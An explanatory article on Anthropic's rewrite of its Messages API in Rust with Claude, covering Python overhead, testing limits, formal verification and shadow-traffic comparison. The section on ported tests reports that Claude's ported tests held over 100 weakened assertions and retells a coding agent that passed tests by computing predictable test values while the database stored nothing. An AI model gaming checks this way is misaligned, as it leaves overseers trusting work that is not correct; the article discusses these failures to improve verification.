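# Anthropic's rewrite of its Messages API in Rust with Claude

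## The Messages API and why Anthropic rewrote it

The Messages API is the interface through which programs send requests to Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, and receive its replies. On 25 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had moved this service from the programming language Python to Rust. Claude wrote a first version of the new core in about a week, according to Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026). Turning that draft into something customers could rely on took much longer. The Rust code passed about 98% of its tests in April, but general traffic moved to it only in September, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、Claude APIをRustへ全面移行 CPU7割減、初版はClaudeが書く* (2026). Anthropic kept the service running and adding features in the meantime. The new version uses about 70% less processor time per request.

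### One request, from arrival to reply

An API, or application programming interface, is a fixed entry point that other programs can call. The Messages API is the main way customers reach Claude, and Anthropic's own applications, including the programming assistant Claude Code, use it too.

Suppose a travel firm has built an assistant on Claude, and a traveller asks it whether to pack an umbrella for Oslo tomorrow. The firm's program sends Anthropic a structured message containing the name of the Claude model that should answer, a limit on the length of the reply, the conversation so far, and a description of a weather tool that Claude may ask the program to run.

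The service first validates this message by checking that the required fields are there and that the chosen options are compatible. If they aren't, the program gets an error back before any heavy computation begins. The service then converts the message into a prompt, the full text that the model receives. A language model takes in a single sequence of text, so the service joins the instructions, the tool description and the messages in order, with markers that show where each part starts and who wrote it. The resulting prompt is much longer than the traveller's question.

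The service then splits the prompt into tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes, and replaces each one with a number. Separate programs called safety classifiers check the request for dangerous or forbidden content. After that, the model runs on specialised chips and produces its reply one token at a time.

The reply still needs sorting because it can mix ordinary text with thinking (working notes that come before an answer) and tool calls (requests for the customer's program to run a tool on certain inputs). In the Oslo case, Claude would probably think briefly and then call the weather tool with the city and tomorrow's date. The travel firm's program fetches the forecast and sends it with the whole conversation in a second request, and the service repeats every step. An agent, which is a model that works on a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor and a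 terminal, can repeat this loop hundreds of times for a single task.

Engineers call this sequence the request path. Anthropic rewrote the code that runs before and after the model call and did not change the model. Claude models behave the same way when given the same tokens and settings, so a correct port (a rewrite in another language that keeps the program's behaviour) should not affect the quality of the answers. The port can go wrong if the Rust code builds a slightly different prompt or misreads the model's output.

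### Where Python spends the extra time

An interpreter runs Python code by reading its instructions one at a time and carrying them out. A Rust compiler translates the whole program into machine instructions before it runs. The compiler also determines what kind of value each instruction acts on, so neither step is needed at run time.

*Anthropic核心API迁至Rust，性能大幅优化* (2026), from the Chinese technology site ITBear, reports that the Python version of the Messages API was burdened by overhead from creating objects, freeing memory and switching between tasks.

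In Python every value, even a whole number, is an object with its own record in memory, which holds the value's type, its content and a count of how many parts of the program refer to it. On an ordinary 64-bit machine, a small whole number takes 28 bytes this way, and a list needs another 8 bytes to point to it. Rust can store the same number in 4 bytes, directly beside the other numbers in the list. A prompt of 100,000 tokens therefore takes about 3.6 megabytes in a plain Python list and 0.4 megabytes in Rust, and the Python interpreter may have to create the objects one after another. This is a worst case, since Python programmers can hand such work to libraries written in faster languages. But in general, Python does worse the more separate small values a step handles.

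Python also has to do work while a program runs to free memory. Whenever part of the program starts or stops using an object, the interpreter updates the object's count, and it frees the memory when the count reaches zero. Rust's compiler works out beforehand where most values go out of use and inserts the instruction to free them there. Rust also lets a function "borrow" a value, reading it in place instead of copying it. Buf, a company that makes tools for passing data between services, describes a Rust library for network services that uses borrowing. Code that only reads a message works on borrowed text and bytes, and makes a copy only if it needs to keep the message. On a benchmark with a lot of text to decode, the library handled about a third more traffic than a rival at high load and spent much less processor time allocating memory. Careful memory handling can explain that gain, but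 the choice of language can't, because the rival is also written in Rust. Buf adds that the library already runs in production at Anthropic, which shows that the company had some experience with Rust services but not that the Messages API uses the library.

A server like this one has many requests open at once, most of them waiting for something, and it keeps switching between them. In Python, this switching also goes through the interpreter. Standard Python also has a global interpreter lock, which lets only one thread of a program execute Python code at a time. Red Hat (2025), a software company, calls the lock the bottleneck for work that keeps the processor busy, and says that a developer running five agents can often get by but one running five hundred has to rethink the design. The usual way around the lock is to run many copies of the program, each with its own memory, whereas the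 threads of a Rust program can share one copy and use every core of the processor. ITBear's list does not include the lock, so it may have mattered less to Anthropic than the other problems.

Rust takes time and skill to write because the compiler rejects any program in which it cannot establish which part owns each value and which parts may change it. Anthropic had little reason to take on that extra work when it built the Messages API in 2023. Its researchers already used Python widely in their internal code, and the service did little more than pass a request to the model and send the reply back. 日本時事新聞 reports that one engineer from that period described it as basically a request forwarder. Such a service spends nearly all its time waiting for the model, so writing it in Rust would have made it little faster.

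### More traffic, and more work per request

The service had once just forwarded requests, but by late 2025 it put every request through all the steps described above. Python added some overhead at each step.

Traffic grew even faster than the workload per request. Anthropic says traffic grew roughly 1,800-fold between early 2024 and fall 2026, which means it doubled about every three months on average. If traffic here means the number of requests, the service would have needed about 1,800 times the processor time even if each request had kept using the same amount, and the amount per request was rising.

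Cutting processor use per request by 70% lets the same machines handle about 3.3 times as many requests. At the growth rate of those years, traffic increases by that factor in about five months. Anthropic would therefore still need to buy more processors after the move to Rust, but each one could handle more requests, and the saving grows with the size of the service. The move does not reduce the far larger computation on the specialised chips that run the model.

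Latent Space's *How Anthropic ships the #1 LLM in the World safely* is a podcast interview with Katelyn Lesse and Angela Jiang about the engineering behind Anthropic's developer platform, released on 27 October 2026, a month before the blog post. A segment on CPU constraints leads directly into seven minutes on rebuilding the Messages API in Rust, which suggests that processor capacity was a concern for Anthropic's platform team.

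### A refusal in 2024 and a partial rewrite

In 2024, an Anthropic engineer had already proposed moving the API to Rust or to Go, a compiled language from Google that is easier to learn than Rust. A colleague flatly refused, which was sensible by the standards of the time. Engineers generally avoid rewriting a large system that customers depend on, because the work is enormous and no set of tests can guarantee that the new version does everything the old one did.

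The team then followed the textbook advice to rewrite only a slow part. It rewrote the parser, the code that interprets the model's output, in Rust and had the Python service call it. This cut the API's processor use by about 8 to 10%. But the program now crossed between Python and Rust three times for every token of the reply, and each time it had to convert values from one language's format to the other's. Anthropic concluded that the saving did not justify the added complexity.

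A short formula shows why a partial rewrite tends to disappoint. Say the parser accounts for a share *p* of the service's processor time, the Rust version runs *s* times as fast, and the crossings cost a share *c*. The saving is then

*p* × (1 − 1/*s*) − *c*

The saving can never exceed *p*, however fast the new parser is. In a hypothetical example, if the parser took 15% of the processor time, a version ten times as fast would save 13.5%, and crossings between the languages that took 4% would reduce the saving to 9.5%. To save 70%, the faster code has to replace steps that together account for at least 70% of the time, which here means most of the request path. Removing the boundary between the languages also helps because it eliminates *c*.

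LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests on to models from many companies, divides the work between Python and Rust differently. Python still receives each request, checks credentials, chooses the route and runs the customer's own add-ons. An optional Rust core then translates the request into the format of the chosen model's provider and makes the network call. Users switch the core on for one model at a time, and if anything fails, the request falls back to Python. This is a much safer way to start than a full rewrite, and it may well be enough for a gateway. For the Messages API, it would have left much of the work that had become expensive in Python.

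### A first version in about a week

Anthropic had earlier decided against a full rewrite, which in 2024 would have required too much labour. The company says it later attempted one because Claude had become more capable. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its products and systems. The first version of the rewrite took about a week of work.

That version covered the core request path. It existed by April 2026, because the April test result was for the Rust code, but it was far from able to replace the Python service. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026) contrasts the week of coding with the months of testing and human review that followed.

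The Python service kept changing during those months, and the Rust version had to match it. On 28 May, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, a model that accepts a million tokens at once by default. The same day, Anthropic also let developers insert system messages, their standing instructions to the model, in the middle of a conversation. A feature like that changes how the service assembles a prompt, so the Rust code had to reproduce the change.

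### When checking is harder than writing

Anthropic frames the whole project around what it calls the generator–verifier gap, the difference in difficulty between producing a solution and checking it. Its example is Sudoku. Solving a puzzle can take all evening, but it takes a minute or two to check that every row, column and box in a finished grid contains the digits 1 to 9.

Work of this kind suits an AI model well because the model can make many attempts, an easy and reliable check can reject the bad ones, and nobody has to rely on the model to judge its own work. Anthropic gives the example of formal proofs in mathematics, where a proof checker such as Lean can test every step. Another example is rewriting large programs that already have thorough tests. Anthropic reports that when one of its engineers used Claude to rewrite Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in Rust, the new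 code passed Bun's entire existing test suite before the team adopted it. The tests missed nineteen faults that were found afterwards, but these were few enough to fix one by one.

Customers of a live service build on what it actually does, including behaviour that nobody planned or documented. One customer's program may look for a particular phrase in an error message, and another may send an odd combination of options that happens to work. Software engineers call this Hyrum's law: with enough users, somebody comes to depend on every observable behaviour of a system. The tests cover the cases their writers thought of, and nobody can write a definition of "correct" that includes all the others, so Anthropic had to discover many of the rules of its own service during the rewrite.

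The contrast between one week and five months somewhat overstates the point. Claude's one-week draft had many errors, and a fair comparison would count the time spent correcting them as part of producing the solution. From April to September, engineers and Claude both found and fixed differences, but they could fix them only as fast as tests revealed them. The first lesson Anthropic draws is that once writing code is no longer the limit, the speed of checking determines how fast the work goes.

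Anthropic had one advantage over teams writing new software. The Python service was still running, and whatever it did with a request was correct by definition.

### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Anthropic builds the Messages API in Python |
| 2024 | An engineer proposes a move to Go or Rust, and a colleague turns it down |
| Late 2025 | Validation, conversion, token splitting and safety screening have made each request much heavier |
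| April 2026 | The Rust version passes about 98% of its tests, but is not ready for customers |
| 28 May 2026 | Anthropic adds Claude Opus 4.8 and mid-conversation system messages to the API while work on the port continues |
| September 2026 | General customer traffic moves to the Rust version |
| 27 October 2026 | The Latent Space podcast publishes an interview that covers the rebuild |
| 25 November 2026 | Anthropic publishes its account of the migration |

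## What the test suite showed and missed

The Python service came with about 700 integration tests, which automatically check that several parts of a program work together. A typical test might send a request with a tool description and an earlier conversation, then check that both appear in the prompt. Anthropic first judged Claude's draft by this suite, and in April 2026 the draft passed 98% of the tests. But 日本時事新聞 reports that when Anthropic ran live requests through both versions that month, the Rust code prepared the same input for the model as the Python code for only about a quarter of them.

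### How both figures can be true

A pass rate of 98% on 700 tests means about 14 failed. Each situation counts once in the suite, however often it comes up in practice. The live comparison is weighted by request, so a situation that occurs in half of all requests accounts for half of the result.

One bug involved emoji and certain other characters, which Python wrote into the text as numeric codes and Rust wrote as the characters themselves. The difference probably came from Python's standard library for JSON, a text format programs use to exchange structured data. By default, the library replaces every character outside the basic English character set with a code, so the degree sign in "°C" becomes \u00b0.

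Suppose the travel firm from the Oslo example describes its weather tool with the words "Temperature in °C" and sends that description with every request. If the service writes tool descriptions in this way, all of the firm's requests will differ between the two versions, whatever the traveller asks. Each request also repeats the conversation's earlier messages, so one emoji in the third message affects every request after it. But a test suite might have only one or two tests with such characters, or none.

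A little arithmetic shows how few bugs it takes. If each bug affects a share *q* of requests, and the bugs strike independently of one another, then

share of requests that match = (1 − *q*₁) × (1 − *q*₂) × … × (1 − *q*ₙ)

One bug that affects 75% of requests, or ten bugs that each affect about 13%, would bring the share down to a quarter. A program could have either problem and still do nearly everything right.

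Matching prompts is also a stricter measure than passing tests, because a test covers only what its author thought to check, while a difference of a few bytes anywhere in the prompt prevents a match. The one-quarter figure therefore probably understates the share of customers who would have received a good answer. Claude can presumably make sense of "\u00b0C", and many of the mismatched requests would probably have led to an equally useful reply. But nobody would know which ones, because Claude accepts almost any text. A slightly wrong prompt causes no error message, and the reply may change without anyone noticing.

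This also limits end-to-end tests, which usually work well. They run through a whole task as a user would, such as putting an item in a basket and paying for it. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends them above all other tests because the feature either works or it doesn't. That is true of a checkout page, but a language model that receives a faulty prompt will usually still produce a fluent answer, so the whole task appears to work.

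The engineers who wrote the 700 tests picked cases that seemed important or had gone wrong before. This is a sensible way to catch known faults, but it makes the 98% pass rate a poor estimate of how often the two programs agree on live requests. If the tests had been a random sample of live requests, judged by the same standard, that pass rate would have put the true share of matching requests between 97% and 99%.

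### Tests that Claude had to port as well

Even the 98% figure was too high. The tests depended on the Python code, so porting the service meant porting them too. An integration test may call a Python function directly or inspect a Python object, and neither exists in the Rust program. Anthropic audited the tests that Claude had ported and found more than 100 places where the new test checked less than the old one. The Bun project avoided this problem because its tests could run unchanged against the new code.

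The line in a test that states what must be true for the test to pass is called an assertion. This invented example shows what happens when a port weakens one:

```
INVENTED TEST, ORIGINAL
Input:   a weather tool described as "Temperature in °C"
Assert:  the prompt contains "Temperature in \u00b0C"

INVENTED TEST, WEAKENED
Input:   a weather tool described as "Temperature in °C"
Assert:  the prompt contains "Temperature in"
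```

The Python service passes both tests. The Rust version writes a literal degree sign into the prompt, so it fails the original test and passes the weakened one. It would also pass the weakened test if it wrote °F or left the unit out.

The aim of the port was parity, meaning the same output as the old version for the same input. The second test is weaker because it no longer checks for this, even if Rust's output is arguably the better of the two. An agent might write such a test because the original test fails, the difference looks cosmetic, and deleting a few characters makes the test pass.

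The pass rate on the original checks was at most the reported 98%, and possibly a good deal lower. Subtracting the number of weakened assertions wouldn't give the exact rate, because one test may contain several assertions, so 100 weakened assertions could be in 100 tests or in 30. Some of them would also have passed at full strength.

freeCodeCamp describes a more extreme version of the same fault, in which language models write tests that assert something trivially true and pass whatever the code does. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, retells another, in which the tests were real but a coding agent found a way round them. The agent made a simple database about six times faster, but the database no longer stored data. The test data followed a predictable pattern, so the program could calculate each value when a test requested it.

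In its training material, Anthropic advises developers to write the test first, save it, and block the agent from editing test files while it fixes the code. This is good advice for an ordinary bug, but it doesn't transfer well to a port in which the agent has to write the test files, because there are no finished tests to lock.

Running the ported tests against the old Python service, where technically possible, would expose tests that Claude had translated wrongly, since the Python service should pass every correct one. It would not expose weakened tests, because they would pass there too. Engineers can find weak assertions through mutation testing, which means breaking the program on purpose and checking whether any test fails. In the example above, replacing the code with the degree sign would reveal the weakness. However, mutation testing takes many runs and finds only the kinds of weakness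 that someone thought to provoke.

*'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, by the Amazon engineer nikomatsakis (2026), describes an approach that takes less work. The agent has to write down why it believes the code meets a requirement and list the functions and tests it relied on. An automatic check fails whenever one of the listed items changes, so the agent has to reconsider. No program can check the reasoning, but a person or another agent can return to it later. For a ported test, the record could hold the old assertion next to the new one, with a reason for any difference. A reviewer could then have read a list of 100 changes instead of having to find them.

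### A million combinations

Even if every weakened assertion had been restored, the tests would not have covered most of the service's behaviour. Customers switch features on and off, and a feature that works alone may fail in combination with another. For instance, thinking and tool calls both change the model output that the parser has to handle.

Twenty on/off features give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. At one second each, testing them all would take about 12 days for each Claude model. Even if each of the 700 tests used a different combination, they would cover about one in 1,500.

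A hundred machines would finish in about three hours, but each additional feature doubles the number of combinations. With 30 features, the same machines would need about four months.

Engineers often settle for testing every pair of features. Twenty features form 190 pairs, and each pair has four settings: both on, both off, only the first on, or only the second on. Eight tests can cover all 760 settings. In the first test, every feature is off, which covers the "both off" setting for every pair. In the other seven, each feature is on in exactly four tests, and no two features are on in the same group of four. Seven tests contain 35 different groups of four, enough for 20 features. Any two of these groups overlap, so every pair is on together at least once. Because the groups differ, each feature is also on at least once without the other.

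The method takes eight seconds instead of 12 days and catches every fault that a single pair of settings is enough to trigger, but it can miss a fault that needs three. Suppose the Rust code went wrong only when a customer used thinking, a tool and a system message in the middle of the conversation. Each of those features appears in four of the eight tests, but no test has to include all three, so all eight could pass despite the fault.

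The larger gap in both methods is that they vary the switches but not the text, and nobody can list every text a customer might send. Even testing all 1,048,576 combinations would miss the degree sign if every test used a tool description in plain English letters.

In a property test, the engineer states a rule that should always hold, and a library generates thousands of inputs to try to break it. Osmani finds these tests particularly useful for rewrites in which the written specification no longer matches what the live service does. The choice of rule matters, though. One standard rule on Osmani's list is that encoding data and then decoding it must give back the original. Python writes the degree sign as a code and Rust writes the plain character, but both decode to the same sign, so both versions would obey the rule on every input while building different prompts.

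### What a mathematical proof would need

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do. A proof checker confirms the proof. Lorica (2026) explains in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* that a proof covers every input its assumptions allow, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody selected. Lorica's example is lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that compressing and then decompressing any file returns the original.

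Formal verification seems to solve the problem of checking a million combinations and an unlimited supply of text. Smith writes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) that until recently it was too expensive for nearly everyone. A month before it described the migration, Anthropic published results that change this. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a collaboration with Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs.

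The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs open-source software on generated inputs to make it crash. Each test feeds data into a library at a particular entry point. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers automatically converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the program fail. The proofs total about 180 million lines. For a program of 18,000 machine instructions, Claude wrote about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. It also found hundreds of bugs that years of testing with generated inputs had missed, and prepared fixes for them. In libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured documents, one such bug made the program write past the end of its allotted memory on certain inputs.

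EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs guarantee that the compiled program, started from any of the 239 entry points, exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The guarantee holds within a mathematical model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system.

The method could cover 123 libraries in large part because "does not crash" is a specification that suits almost any program, so nobody had to work out what each library was for. The same method would be much less useful for the Messages API. Rust's compiler already rules out most memory errors in ordinary code, whereas libexpat is written in C, whose compiler does not. None of the differences in the prompt described so far causes a crash, so a Rust service proven never to crash could still send Claude the wrong text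 on three quarters of requests.

OpenNET reports that Claude also completed a more ambitious proof, showing that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, conforms to RFC 1950, the public standard for its data format. This is much closer to what a port needs, since it concerns whether the output is right. The proof was possible because other people had long before written a standard defining which sequences of bytes are valid.

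Engineers could turn parts of the Messages API's public documentation into a specification and prove, for example, that a request without a required field always produces an error. But such documentation describes what customers may send and what they get back. It need not specify whether the service passes a degree sign to the model as a character or as a code, so a proof based on it would hold either way. The same is true of the service's other undocumented quirks.

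As proofs become easier to produce, this problem becomes more prominent. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had a Claude model restate the code of one of Anthropic's developer tools in mathematical form. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus welcome this as a way to find bugs but deny that it establishes whether the code is correct, because a proof covers only the specification and the model of the program that somebody chose. They think writing the specification and model is now the bottleneck. They work for a company that specialises in formal verification, so they have an interest in stressing the need to do it well, but their reasoning holds regardless.

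An agent could write the specification too. nikomatsakis expects programmers to give general directions and let the agent write the formal statement, at least where the requirement is tedious rather than difficult. For the Messages API, an agent could read the Python code and write a formal rule for each of its quirks. But if it overlooked how the code treats the degree sign, the Rust version would satisfy the specification and still differ from the old service. Someone would still have to check for differences from the Python code, this time in the specification.

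Requiring the Rust version to build the same prompt as the Python version for every request is a short, exact specification that covers every quirk without listing any. Proving that the Rust version meets it would require a mathematical model of the Python interpreter and of each library the service uses. The engineers would also have to repair the proof whenever a colleague changed the Python code, which happened throughout the migration. This might be worth the effort for a small, stable piece of the request path, but for the whole service it was far easier to give both versions the same request and compare the outputs.

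## Comparing the two versions on live traffic

In software testing, an oracle is whatever testers accept as the standard of correct output. Anthropic used the running Python service as the oracle for the Rust version. Its engineers sent customers' real requests through both versions and compared the results. 日本時事新聞 calls this technique by its usual name, shadowing, and engineers call the copied requests shadow traffic.

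Customers received only the Python service's replies, so a mistake in the Rust version could not reach them.

### One request through both versions

Suppose the travel firm from the Oslo example describes its weather tool as "Friendly forecasts 🙂". When a traveller asks about the umbrella, the comparison goes like this:

1. The firm's request arrives, and each version gets a copy.
2. Each version validates the request, builds a prompt and splits it into tokens. A comparison program checks Rust's results against Python's along the way.
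3. The model runs once, on Python's prompt.
4. The Python service sorts the model's output into text, thinking and tool calls, and sends the result to the firm.
5. The Rust version receives a recording of the same model output and sorts it too. The comparison program checks this result against Python's.

A request that the service refuses is also useful. If the firm leaves out a required field, both versions should return the same error.

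Comparing the two versions at several stages helps engineers locate a fault. A difference in the prompt usually causes a difference in the tokens, so engineers should start with the earliest stage where the versions differ.

Shadow comparisons often cover only the final response. *Tap compare testing for service migration*, an engineer's guide to the technique, describes sending the new service each request together with the old service's response. The new service computes its own response and compares the two afterwards, so users never wait for it. Comparing final responses is enough for an ordinary service, but not for the Messages API, which has a language model in the middle of its request path.

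Even two correct programs can produce replies that differ in details such as timestamps and newly generated IDs. The guide recommends ignoring these details or converting them to a common form before comparing, and it treats 10.0 and 10 as equal. This is fine for a response that another program will read as a number, but in a prompt it would hide a real difference, because the model receives 10.0 and 10 as different text.

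### Why the model runs only once

Claude can reply differently to the same prompt. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the service draws one at random. Each token affects the probabilities of later ones, so two replies that differ in one early word may have little in common by the end.

Suppose two runs on the same prompt agree on the next token 99% of the time, as long as they have agreed so far. The chance of two identical 300-token replies is then 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If each version had called the model separately, about 95% of these comparisons would have failed even with perfect Rust code. Turning off random sampling would help but might not be enough, because the chips can round their sums slightly differently depending on what else they are processing. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one is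 chosen.

Engineers could instead compare average behaviour across many replies, but this takes far more data. Suppose a faulty prompt lowers the chance that Claude calls the weather tool from 60% to 55%. A standard statistical test would need about 1,500 replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Comparing the prompts directly can reveal the fault with a single request.

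Running the model a second time would also have counted each request twice towards customers' bills and usage limits. 日本時事新聞 reports that Anthropic avoided this by running the model once and feeding its output to the Rust version.

The single run also saved a lot of computation. When Uber replaced a Python service that handled access to stored data, it had both the old and new versions carry out each request it checked, which doubled the number of requests. Doing the same with Claude would have doubled the work of the specialised chips. Anthropic's method duplicates only the steps around the model, which take much less computation. If the Rust version already used about 70% less processor time than Python during the comparison, shadowing a request added only about 30% to the processor time of those steps, plus the time needed for the comparison itself.

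A little notation shows why engineers can check the steps before and after the model separately. Let *B* stand for everything the service does before the model call, *M* for the model and *A* for everything afterwards. For a request *x*, the customer receives

Python: *A*ₚ(*M*(*B*ₚ(*x*)))

Rust: *A*ᵣ(*M*(*B*ᵣ(*x*)))

If *B*ᵣ(*x*) equals *B*ₚ(*x*), the model receives the same prompt from both versions, so each possible reply has the same probability under both. If *A*ᵣ also handles every reply the same way as *A*ₚ, customers can't tell from what they receive which version they are using, although individual replies still vary.

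The replay checks only the reply that Claude happened to give. If Claude calls the weather tool, the comparison covers how the Rust version handles that call, but not how it would handle the plain-text answer Claude might have given instead. Common kinds of reply soon turn up in other requests, but an unusual one may take a long time to appear.

### Twelve bytes against four

Python's JSON library uses one numeric code for the degree sign but two for the emoji in the travel firm's tool description. Each code has four hexadecimal (base-16) digits, so it can represent only 65,536 values, and 🙂 is number 128,578 in Unicode, the international list of characters.

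JSON deals with this by splitting the number. Subtracting 65,536 leaves 63,042, which is 61 × 1,024 + 578. The first code stores the 61 and the second stores the 578, each added to a starting value reserved for this purpose (d800 and dc00 in hexadecimal). The result is \ud83d\ude42. The Rust version wrote the emoji itself, which takes four bytes in UTF-8, the usual way of storing text:

```
Python:  \ud83d\ude42    12 characters, 12 bytes
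Rust:    🙂              1 character, 4 bytes (f0 9f 99 82)
```

Claude receives this text undecoded, so the tool description ends in an emoji in one version and in a row of backslashes, letters and digits in the other.

As with the degree sign, neither version reports an error, because the model can process any sequence of tokens. But the probability of each output token depends on the whole prompt, so replacing the emoji with a code may shift those probabilities slightly.

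This probably makes no difference most of the time, but if a traveller asks what the tool's description says, Claude might print the code instead of the emoji. If Claude were about equally likely to call the tool or answer without it, a small shift could also change which it does.

### Finding bugs without reading conversations

The prompts contain customers' private text. The comparison program has to process it, but the engineers don't have to read it. According to 日本時事新聞, Anthropic's team did not read customers' requests or Claude's replies. It recorded only the stage at which a difference arose, where in the text it began and how long it was. These three details form a fingerprint of the difference. For the emoji, the record might look like this:

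```
INVENTED RECORD
Stage:     building the prompt
Position:  tool descriptions
Size:      Python's text is 8 bytes longer
```

A million records like this may come from only a few bugs. A program can group records with the same fingerprint and count them, so the team can start with the bugs that affect the most requests. Anthropic then gave each group to a Claude agent to investigate.

Fingerprints don't correspond perfectly to bugs, though. The emoji bug changes the length of the text by a different amount depending on the character:

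| Character | Python | Rust | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ° | 6 bytes | 2 bytes | 4 bytes |
| 雨 ("rain" in Japanese) | 6 bytes | 3 bytes | 3 bytes |
| 🙂 | 12 bytes | 4 bytes | 8 bytes |

If the fingerprint contained the exact size, this one bug would produce at least three fingerprints, and a description with two emoji would add a fourth. A position counted in bytes from the start of the prompt would also vary from one customer to the next, so a position that refers to a part of the prompt, such as the tool descriptions, is more useful for grouping.

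Splitting one bug into several groups mostly wastes effort, because several agents may look for the same cause. It's worse if two bugs share a fingerprint, because an engineer may fix one and assume nothing else is wrong. But the fingerprint would keep appearing in new comparisons, which would reveal the remaining bug.

The tap-compare guide also advises engineers to log identifiers and fingerprints rather than full requests and responses, which can easily leak users' data if stored after every mismatch. This slows debugging, because engineers can't read the failing request, where they might spot the emoji at once. If they know only that Python's text is eight bytes longer, they have to guess what sort of request could cause that, and then write one to test the guess.

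### From GitHub to Reddit

Anthropic's account of the migration links to GitHub's *Scientist* (2016), a post that introduced a tool for this kind of comparison. GitHub, which hosts software projects, needed to rewrite the code that decides who may access each project. A mistake could lock people out of their own work or let strangers in.

An engineer using Scientist marks the old code as the "control" and the new code as the "candidate". The tool runs both in random order, records whether their results differ and how long each took, and returns only the control's result. If the candidate crashes, Scientist records the crash and hides it from the user. In the post's sample record, the old code denies a user access to a project and the new code grants it.

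GitHub argues that tests aren't enough for such a rewrite because real data contains errors. Users get used to what the old program does with those errors, and nobody thinks to write a test for it. GitHub therefore calls a new system's behaviour on production data "the only true test" of whether it matches the old one. That goes a bit too far, since tests can cover cases that haven't come up in production yet.

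According to sysdesign-wiki, an online collection of notes on system design, GitHub was still using Scientist in 2025 to compare the speed of an old and a new search system on 1% of searches in Issues, its tool for tracking bugs and tasks.

Reddit's recent migration of its comment system to Go resembles Anthropic's more closely. According to InfoQ's *Reddit Migrates Comment Backend from Python to Go Microservice to Halve Latency* (2025), Reddit sent part of its live traffic to the new service and compared the responses with those from the old service. Users received only the old service's responses.

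Posting comments was harder to test than reading them. Posting a comment changes several data stores, so the new Go service could have posted everything twice. Reddit gave it separate copies of the stores for the comparison. Even so, the engineers found that the Python programs couldn't at first read some of the data the Go service had written. They also saw false alarms when a user changed something between the Go service's write and the comparison.

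### What a run without mismatches proves

In April 2026, when only about a quarter of the prompts matched, a few requests would have been enough to show that the Rust version wasn't ready. Deciding what to conclude is harder once the comparisons no longer show differences.

Suppose a share *p* of all requests would produce a mismatch. If the requests are independent of one another, the chance that *n* of them all match is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest mismatch rate that a clean run leaves reasonably plausible:

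(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this bound the rule of three. With an illustrative *n* of one million, a run with no mismatches gives 95% confidence that the true mismatch rate is below about three in a million. One mismatch would raise the limit to about 4.7 in a million, and two would raise it to about 6.3.

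At a rate of three in a million, a service with a billion requests a month (also an illustrative number) would have 3,000 mismatches a month. The run would have to be a thousand times longer to bring that limit down to three.

Real requests aren't independent, either, because one customer's requests repeat much of the same text. In the extreme case, where all requests from one customer are alike, engineers learn little more from a million requests spread evenly over 2,000 customers than they would from 2,000 requests. The limit then becomes 3/2,000, or 0.15% of customers.

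A low overall rate can also hide a complete failure for one customer. If a customer sends one in every million requests, a random sample of a million has about a 37% chance of containing none of them. In that case, the Rust version could get every one of this customer's requests wrong without any of those errors appearing in the sample.

Engineers can reduce this risk by shadowing every request that uses a rare combination of features, such as thinking, a tool and a system message in the middle of a conversation, instead of shadowing the same small percentage of all requests. They can also list the combinations that no customer used during the comparison and write tests for them, so that those cases are covered before a customer runs into them.

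Strictly speaking, the count of matches starts again whenever someone changes the code. If the change affects only one small step, most earlier matches are still good evidence, but a fix to the code that assembles every prompt calls for a fresh run.

### Bills, limits and timing

GitHub uses Scientist only for operations that read data, because a second copy that writes to the same database can damage the data. The Messages API is easier to test this way than Reddit's comment system, because each request contains the whole conversation. The Rust version can build most of the prompt without looking anything up in a database that may have changed in the meantime.

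Billing and usage limits are harder to check because the service has to keep a running record for each customer. Running the model only once avoids generating a second set of tokens, but the shadow copy also must not change the customer's real totals. The tap-compare guide suggests, for instance, letting the new code decide whether to charge a card but replacing the payment step with one that does nothing or only records the decision.

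For the Messages API, this approach could reveal that the Rust version counted 12,000 tokens where the Python version counted 11,900. It wouldn't show whether the Rust version updates the real totals correctly, or whether a limit still works when a customer sends 50 requests at once. Engineers need to test those separately, preferably with made-up accounts.

Timing also caused trouble for Datadog, a company that makes monitoring software. It had an AI agent write a program meant to behave like Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory. Some of the agent's error messages looked reasonable but differed from those of Redis. Datadog ran a simple reference program alongside the new one and compared their responses after every operation. This caught basic errors but couldn't test behaviour that depended on timing, so the company added simulations with deliberate failures.

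Replaying Claude's recorded replies has a similar weakness. A recording supplies the right tokens in the right order, but the Rust version also has to handle a customer disconnecting halfway through a reply, the model stalling or traffic suddenly doubling. Engineers can replay a recording slowly or cut it off early, but they have to think to do so, as with an ordinary test.

### Copying old bugs and keeping up with new features

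The comparison treats the Python service's output as correct, even when that output comes from a bug. It would therefore report a mismatch if the Rust version fixed the bug and a match if it reproduced it. The emoji is a mild example, because a developer starting from scratch would probably prefer 🙂 in the prompt to a 12-character code.

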